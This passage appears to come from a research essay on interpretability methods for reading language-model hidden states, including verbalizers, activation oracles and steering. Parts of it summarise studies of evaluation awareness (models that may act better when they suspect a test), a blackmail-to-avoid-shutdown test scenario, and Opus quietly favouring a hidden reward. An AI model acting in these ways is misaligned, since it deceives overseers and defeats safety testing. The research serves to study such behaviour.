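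Claims that recurred across tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers described the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often the claims made at the final token appeared at the earlier ones. They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing a true claim worsened it more on average than removing a false one, but the results were too noisy to show whether any individual claim was true.

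All of these checks concern claims about the text, such as that the letter mentions a gauge log, which are easy to verify. Claims about the model's own view, such as that it suspects Hale of exaggerating, are harder to check. It seems reasonable to expect repeated themes to be more reliable for these claims too, but this is an assumption. Neighbouring tokens have similar hidden states and are decoded by the same verbalizer, so a systematic mistake could recur just as a true claim does.

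More training may make confabulation worse, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as they trained their readers. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that unsupported details increased with training under the standard method, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting the model's behaviour. Lek, Xia and colleagues replaced the usual goal of reconstructing a single hidden state with one that rewards descriptions for distinguishing whole distributions of possible states. This kept the gains in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported details. Their experiments covered Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models.

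*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tries a more direct remedy. At the end of training, a judge model rewarded verifiably true claims and penalised verifiably false ones. Fifty extra steps of this training substantially improved the accuracy of claims about the text. When the researchers applied the reward throughout training instead, the descriptions became vague and heavily hedged.

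This remedy could discourage verbalizers from reporting unvoiced views, because the judge rewards claims that match the text. It can't reward a correct claim about an unvoiced view, and it might penalise one that the text seems to contradict. That may be why the treated verbalizers became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had injected into the hidden states, the one clear loss they report.

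### A description that fits the state and misstates it

Denamganaï's test showed that a description can identify its hidden state and still contain a false claim that the reconstructor barely penalises. The real description won 60% of comparisons with rivals that had one claim changed, but the 95% interval of 47–73% includes chance.

This is because the angle between the rebuilt and original states depends little on any single claim in the description. Using another conversation's description increased the angle by about 24 degrees, but changing one claim increased it by only 0.06 degrees, about as much as swapping one word at random. So if a description of Hale's letter said "nurse" instead of "engineer", the reconstruction would probably be almost as good.

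Denamganaï's reconstructor could compare each description with the actual hidden state, an advantage that human readers lack. The experiment treats the verbalizer's own description as the true one, but that description may contain false claims, so some of the rivals could have lost very little by changing a claim that was already wrong. The experiment also tested only one checkpoint, and only claims about the content of the conversation.

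A reader can also detect something real in the hidden state but mislabel it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude suspected a test, and found that descriptions mentioned testing less often, or no more often, after they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that the same pattern would appear if the state represented only how artificial a prompt looks, and not a belief about being tested. Similarly, the readout "suspects the customer is lying" for Hale's letter might come from a state that represents only an unusual amount of detail. Both descriptions would fit the same letters, so checking which letters produce the readout wouldn't show which description is right.

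### Blind spots that come from training

A reader can also omit something that the hidden state contains. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on states from the model under investigation, to familiarize it with that model, can cause such omissions.

One experiment used copies of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", while giving hints about it. Oracles were then trained on states from the original Qwen or from one of the copies, with the same questions and answers each time. For copies trained entirely on the hinting game, the oracle trained on the original model's states named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on states from copies with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and those trained on states from copies with the same secret named it only 35% of the time.

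The blind spot was specific to the word. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and the oracle trained on a "moon" model did the reverse. A probe could still identify the secret from the oracle's own hidden states well above chance, so the information had reached the oracle but was missing from its answer. Removing the changes training had made to the oracle's middle layers, especially 18–23, partly restored the missing word.

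A likely cause, though the experiments don't establish it, is that the secret left a trace in every state the oracle trained on but never helped it answer a question, so the oracle could have learned to ignore the trace. If so, the heating company should be careful about training a reader on its own model. The service agent's character would be present in nearly every conversation, and the reader might learn to ignore it. A reader trained on the original model could be the better choice.

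The effect was much smaller for copies that had learned to refuse requests for the secret, and all the oracles read those copies less accurately. Bersia and Gaintseva also used only one base model and one game. But their result still shows that when a reader doesn't report a trait, this is weak evidence that the target doesn't represent it.

### Asking again and keeping the answers that agree

A reader usually gives an answer even when the hidden state supports none. To address this, Bauer and colleagues keep an answer only if at least eight of ten samples agree.

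Sampling one answer to each of 1,000 questions about the secret word in Taboo would give about 466 right answers and 534 wrong ones. The filter would keep answers to 194 of those questions, and about 183 of them (94.3%) would be right. It removes nearly all the errors but also more than half of the correct answers. Someone who plans to act on a readout about a customer would probably accept that tradeoff, while an auditor looking for leads might prefer a lower threshold and check more false alarms.

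Agreement shows that an answer is stable, not that it is true of the target. The oracle that kept answering "10" and "12" to arithmetic problems might pass an agreement test on many of them. A reader that associates boilers with older engineers could describe Hale the same way in all ten samples. The company would therefore need to repeat the ten samples with no hidden state, and again with a state from a very different customer's letter. If "older engineer" is just as common in those samples, the agreement comes from the reader's own associations and isn't evidence of how the target model represents Hale.

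## Does a correct readout show what shaped the output?

A reader can describe a hidden state correctly without revealing why the model wrote what it did. The heating company's model may well represent M. Hale as out of patience, and a good reader may report this, but the reply about the boiler could still have been the same, word for word, for a cheerful customer.

### Information the output doesn't depend on

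Training rewards a model for predicting every later token, which can lead it to keep information that may never matter. Hale's mood would help predict Hale's next letter even if it has no bearing on when the engineer calls. Later layers also respond only to some directions in the hidden state. Suppose a state had two numbers, one for the customer's anger and one for the urgency of the fault, and later layers computed the next word from 0 × anger + 3 × urgency. A probe could read the anger perfectly, but changing the anger value would never change the word. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls such information epiphenomenal.

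In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear classifier recovered the true answer perfectly, although one of the models studied never gave that answer to a "rival". Adding small amounts of the classifier's direction to this model's hidden states left all 1,000 answers to rivals untruthful. The model may not have used the information when answering, or the additions may have been too small to overcome a very strong tendency to answer rivals untruthfully.

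A model can use information even when steering fails to change its answer. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that, on medical questions, a probe's confidence about a case was unrelated to how much steering changed the answer (r = −0.002). Yet erasing the probed concept lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. The model apparently relied on something in that part of its hidden state, but one fixed direction couldn't isolate it.

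Holmov and colleagues tested whether a model used its estimate of a user's intent by editing that estimate and keeping the request the same. The equivalent measurement for Hale's mood is:

effect = P(apology | letter, mood edited to cheerful) − P(apology | letter, original mood)

The letter has to stay the same because a cheerful rewrite would also give the model cheerful words to respond to directly. The researcher also needs a specific prediction, because almost any large disturbance will change the reply. If the readout is right and the mood affects the reply, this edit should make the reply less apologetic.

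### Editing the description

With a natural language autoencoder, a researcher can make such a change in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edit the verbalizer's description z to get a new description z′. The reconstructor turns both into states, and they add the difference to the target model's state h:

Δ = R(z′) − R(z)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the length of the added vector as a fraction of the length of h.

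They tried this on the couplet whose second line ends in "rabbit", using Claude Opus 4.6. In the description of the state at the line break, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then steered the model at that one token. This worked about half the time. With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but some lines became incoherent, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

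The state at the line break can therefore affect the rhyme. But the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the vector may simply have made that word more likely, regardless of what the model had been planning.

Their other experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the code, it always gave an odd number. The researchers took descriptions of the state at the end of the code and changed "reward" to "penalty", so "even is rewarded" became "even is penalized". They averaged the resulting vectors over five descriptions and added the average at that one token. Opus became much more likely to give an odd number, and it always replied with a number.

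This is stronger evidence because the edit didn't mention odd or even numbers. Any reference to even numbers was the same in both descriptions and should largely cancel out in the subtraction. A vector that only promoted the new words would have made Opus more likely to write about penalties. To affect the choice of number, the vector had to interact with what Opus already represented about even numbers.

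Random vectors were less effective than the edit, so the edit's content made a difference. This comparison was needed because Opus's preference for even numbers was fragile. It depended on the size of the reward, and the experiment did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface. Any push at the same token might have been enough to make Opus go back to doing what the user asked.

This control doesn't rule out that the vector merely weakened Opus's representation of the reward. Opus gives odd numbers when there is no reward, so weakening that representation would produce the same result as making Opus expect a penalty. In either case Opus would have been using information about the reward, but it would have taken in the new content only if it came to expect a penalty. A better test would require an answer that the model doesn't give by default. Šekrst and Geld add that Opus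 may respond to the vector as it would to a new line in the prompt saying that even numbers are penalised, so its original choice need not have come from a belief about rewards.

The strength of the intervention is another reason for caution. In the autoencoder that Denamganaï tested, changing one token of a description moved the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees, when the reconstruction was already 22 degrees from the real state. Two unit vectors 1.6 degrees apart differ by a vector of length 0.028. Steering with α = 0.5, the strength at which "rabbit" disappeared, would enlarge such a difference, and any error in it, about 18 times. The edits to the couplet changed many words, so they probably needed less enlargement.

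Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried replacing the state with the edited reconstruction, scaled to the original length. This did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. In Claude Haiku 3.5, the replacement consistently produced "mouse" when they used an autoencoder for the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) used edited descriptions to shorten a model's reasoning. When Qwen3-1.7B is about to check its work, the verbalizer's description often predicts a word such as "Wait". Vitenko replaced this prediction with one about continuing the solution at 35 points in a single piece of reasoning, then averaged the differences into one direction. Adding this direction at paragraph breaks shortened Qwen's output on a set of school mathematics problems by 45.8% and reduced accuracy by only 0.82 percentage points.

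A direction made from edited text can therefore work on new problems, but this doesn't show that the original descriptions were accurate. Vitenko did not test whether the same replacement text would have worked without the original descriptions. A direction built from the opposite edit, which inserted doubt, did not make Qwen express more doubt. If the effect followed the meaning of the text, both edits should have worked.

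### Unvoiced suspicion of a test

The service agent might suspect that Hale's letter is a test by the developers. Researchers worry about this suspicion, called evaluation awareness, because a model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it otherwise would. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer called Kyle will shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail Kyle and didn't mention a test, but the verbalizer's descriptions referred to a scenario constructed to manipulate the model.

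Nobody can directly observe whether Opus suspected it was being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made three changes that should raise or lower any suspicion and checked whether the descriptions changed accordingly. For each transcript, they described the states at 50 random tokens of Claude's response. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if a grader found that at least one description referred to an evaluation.

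The descriptions indicated awareness of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, Claude never voiced any suspicion. In real use, the descriptions indicated this awareness in 2 of 50 ordinary transcripts (4%) from the programming tool Claude Code, and both of those conversations were about designing evaluations.

However, a rule that counts a transcript as aware when just one of 50 descriptions mentions an evaluation is sensitive to rare mistakes. If each description had a 0.1% chance of wrongly mentioning an evaluation, and mistakes were independent, 4.9% of transcripts would count as aware (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). Text that looks like a benchmark could easily cause more mistakes. One excerpt that counted as awareness was "Consistent with swebench task format", which refers to a well-known coding benchmark. It describes the task's format and doesn't establish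 that Claude suspected it was being evaluated.

The steering test kept the evaluation prompts the same. The researchers subtracted the states for a control prompt from those for a prompt saying the model was being tested. On all six evaluations, adding this difference increased the share of transcripts that counted as aware, and subtracting it reduced the share. The increase mainly shows that the verbalizer can detect something the researchers put there. The reduction is more informative, because it suggests the original states contained something to remove.

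In the third test, Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, an exam question about an unknown chemical became a message from someone who had just made it in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several differences were within the noise.

Together, these results show that the descriptions track something that differs between evaluations and real use. That is enough to compare two versions of a test and choose the one that seems less artificial. But the scores don't measure how strong the suspicion is. A score of 20% doesn't mean that Claude thinks there is a 20% chance of a test, and sampling 100 tokens instead of 50 would probably have raised the score. The results also don't answer Šekrst and Geld's objection that the state may represent only how artificial a prompt looks. Finally, the tests compare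 conditions with descriptions, not with Claude's behavior. To find out whether suspicion prevented blackmail, the researchers would have to reduce it and count how often Claude blackmailed Kyle.

The blackmail test allows a partial check of the descriptions' accuracy because it was the only evaluation in which Claude voiced suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts. The descriptions indicated awareness less often than Claude's own words did. The researchers point out that 50 tokens are a small sample of a response that runs to thousands. But sparse sampling can't explain why descriptions of tokens right next to the voiced suspicion didn't mention it.

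### A model that marks its suspicion

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to write "§" in its answers whenever it believes it is being evaluated. (A model organism is a model trained to have a property that researchers want to study.) The training used about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that write "§" under the same condition. Further training made the model mention evaluation much less in its reasoning, but it still wrote the marker in its answers.

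The marker labels each prompt individually. A prompt's source is not a reliable label, because real users sometimes test a model, and a model may take a benchmark question for an ordinary request. The table shows the percentage of answers containing the marker for prompts from MMLU, HarmBench (harmful requests), and WildChat (real user conversations).

| Condition | MMLU | HarmBench | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
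| Nothing said about evaluation | 99.7 | 5.0 | 14.8 |
| Told that this is an evaluation | 99.9 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Told that this is not an evaluation | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Steered towards evaluation | 99.9 | 40.8 | 37.5 |
| Steered towards deployment | 90.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

In the MMLU column, one sentence in the system prompt almost eliminated the marker, so the marker isn't just a response to multiple-choice questions. Without such a sentence, the model relied mainly on cues that a prompt was a test question. It largely ignored cues about the user's intentions, even though the original Qwen model sometimes mentioned them.

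Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the marker from hidden states that came before it. They used linear probes, activation oracles and the Jacobian Lens, a variant of the logit lens that approximates the remaining layers instead of skipping them. They built all three on the original Qwen, so none could have learned what the marker meant. The best position was just before the model began to reason. Across four sets of prompts, the best version of each method at that position had a median AUC of 0.66 for the probes, 0.72 for the Jacobian Lens and 0.63 for the oracle (0.5 is chance). On one of the four sets, none of these was clearly better than chance. The scores are probably too high, because the researchers picked the best of many readouts after seeing the results.

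The test may be unfair to the readers, because if the model recognises an evaluation only partway through its reasoning, the earlier state may not contain that recognition. Donnelly and colleagues also didn't test natural language autoencoders, so their results don't contradict the findings on Opus 4.6. Still, the cues were conspicuous, which should have made the task easier than detecting a vague suspicion about Hale's letter.

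The steering direction was almost useless as a probe. Its median AUC at the best position was 0.49, yet adding it to the hidden states more than doubled the marker rate on WildChat. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) similarly reports vectors that make a model perform a task even though the task can't be read from its hidden states with the logit lens. So changing a behaviour by steering along a direction doesn't show that the same direction can be used to detect when the behaviour will occur naturally.

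### Effects that the test itself creates

Steering can also add an influence that was absent from the original run. A strong push towards "furious customer" would probably produce a grovelling reply even if the model had never represented Hale's mood. Patching seems safer because it uses a state from a real run, but patching only part of that state causes problems.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how. Suppose again that a state has two numbers. The first is 1 for an angry letter and −1 for a cheerful one, but no later layer responds to it. The second is 0 for both letters, although a higher value would make the reply more apologetic. The angry state is a = (1, 0) and the cheerful state is b = (−1, 0). A researcher now patches from the angry run into the cheerful one, but only along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2:

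patched state = b + (a·v − b·v)v = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, so the reply becomes more apologetic. Neither letter had activated this number, and Makelov and colleagues call its direction dormant. The number that tracks anger has no effect on the reply. The changed reply therefore gives the false impression that v carries the customer's anger and the model uses it.

They found an apparent case in GPT-2, in a part of the model that earlier work had judged almost irrelevant to the task. They expect such cases to be common inside MLPs, where many directions have no effect on the next operation, and less common in the residual stream.

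Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, regard these cases as facts about how networks spread information over many neurons, and object to calling them illusions. The proposed test for an illusion removes the part of a direction that the next layer ignores and checks whether the effect survives. Wu and colleagues show that this test can reject a good explanation. In a toy network from the original paper, Makelov and colleagues treat the one hidden unit that carries the signal as the right answer, but the test leaves only 20% of that unit's effect, so the unit would also count as an illusion. Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because patching in the MLP layers produced the intended answer at most 4.2% of the time.

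Wu and colleagues are right that the check is unreliable. But explaining why the company's model wrote a particular reply requires knowing what happened in the unaltered run. A pathway that was inactive in that run can't explain the reply, whether or not its later activation counts as an illusion.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose a simpler comparison, in which the researcher also copies the whole state. In the example above, this turns (−1, 0) into (1, 0) and leaves the reply unchanged, so the effect of patching along v is suspect. Patching along the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, gives (0, −1) and makes the reply less apologetic. The two effects, +1 and −1, add up to the zero effect of copying everything. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects add up in this way whenever a researcher splits a state into perpendicular parts. One part can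 therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction.

This happens often when an algorithm chooses the direction. In the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching one learned direction moved the model's judgment of a film review three times as far as replacing the entire review did. The algorithm was rewarded for making the effect as large as possible. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained it to match the real effect, most of the excess disappeared. For the couplet, a useful comparison would be to copy the whole state from a poem that does rhyme on "mouse".

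A causal test can also miss a real cause. In Xu's experiment, removing a persona at a single token barely changed the model's answers, but Beckmann and Butlin changed a character by editing the KV cache across many tokens and layers. If an edit at the end of Hale's letter has no effect, the model may still be using its view of Hale from other tokens or layers.

A researcher therefore needs to check that the intervention can change the output where it should. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), steering hidden states towards a different answer at the position where the model states its answer changed none of 400 answers. The paper therefore treats its steering results as uninterpretable, not as evidence that the model ignores the decoded information.

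### Character information or a character at work

Suppose the company's test succeeds. According to the readout, the service agent suspects Hale of inventing the fourth breakdown. Changing "suspects" to "trusts" makes the reply warmer, and copying whole states has a similar effect, but random vectors don't. One interpretation is that the model used information about a character, much as it might use the date on the letter, to represent what a suspicious agent would write and then produced that. Another is that there was a suspicious character whose attitudes affected how the model interpreted and weighed everything else in the letter.

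Philosophers disagree about how much evidence the second interpretation needs. As Beckmann and Butlin explain, interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. Representationalists also want to find an internal representation that functions as a belief. Even then, it isn't obvious whose belief it would be. Beckmann and Butlin think the strongest candidates are the model as it runs in one conversation, a persona that exists within a single conversation, and a persona that can recur across many.

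Some hidden-state evidence suggests that a persona does more than supply facts. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They then gave the model a ready-made conversation in which an assistant talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The classifier still worked on general science questions, but it now labeled false answers to questions about chakras as true. A science fiction story about a conscious language model produced a much weaker change than a conversation in which the assistant discussed its own consciousness, so the subject matter alone doesn't explain such reversals.

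This could mean that the character affects what the model treats as true, but the representation seems more likely to track what each role would assert. It flipped back and forth with each speaker when two copies of a model argued, in a scripted conversation, about whether they were conscious. Lampinen and colleagues also favour role-play over a change in the model's beliefs. They took the hidden states after the answer was already in place, so they can't show that the flipped representation influenced any answer.

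The steering experiment used a different direction, taken from just before the answer. With no earlier conversation, steering made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras. After the chakras conversation, the same steering made it more likely to answer "no". In the conversation about consciousness, the effect stayed much the same throughout. A causal test that succeeds when the company's model is acting as a service agent may therefore give the opposite result when the model is acting as a solicitor.

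Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) provide better causal evidence in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks, calculated how strongly it preferred each task, and trained a probe to predict these preferences from its hidden states. The probe scored harmful responses 4.52 points below harmless ones for the ordinary Assistant but 1.15 points above them for an evil persona, a reversal like the one in the earlier phishing email example. A similar probe on a separate text-embedding model, which read the same conversations, scored harmful responses lower in both cases (by 3.23 and 1.01 points). The reversal therefore seems to depend on something Gemma computes about the persona, not just on the text.

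The direction also influenced choices. Gilg and colleagues added it at the words of one task and subtracted it at the words of the other. Across six personas, reversing the signs changed the chance of choosing the first task from about 5% to 95%. Under the ordinary Assistant, a random direction of the same strength had no effect. Steering could make the evil persona choose a harmless task, so the direction doesn't simply make the model follow its persona prompt more closely. In open-ended conversation, steering appeared to make the evil persona more evil and a contrarian persona more contrarian, but it had no measurable effect on how evil the Assistant was.

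One would expect these results if characters share some machinery for judging what is good, and each character determines which options it rates highly. But a model that only predicts what characters would do would also need to represent how much the current character likes each option. Strengthening that representation would change the predicted choice in the same way. The shared machinery may also be specific to some models. The steering methods tested didn't produce a similar effect in the larger Qwen-3.5-122B. In that model, a probe trained on the ordinary Assistant also failed to predict the preferences of a version fine-tuned to be a sadist.

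How widely an edit changes the model's behaviour could help decide between the two interpretations. If changing "suspects" to "trusts" alters only one phrase in the reply to Hale, we need only say that the model used a piece of information. But the same change might also make the agent stop asking for proof, offer more compensation and read an ambiguous sentence more generously, when handling other customers' letters as well as Hale's. The idea of a suspicious character would then predict the model's behaviour better than any single fact about Hale. An interpretationist could accept that as enough, while a representationalist would still want to know which hidden states connect these responses.
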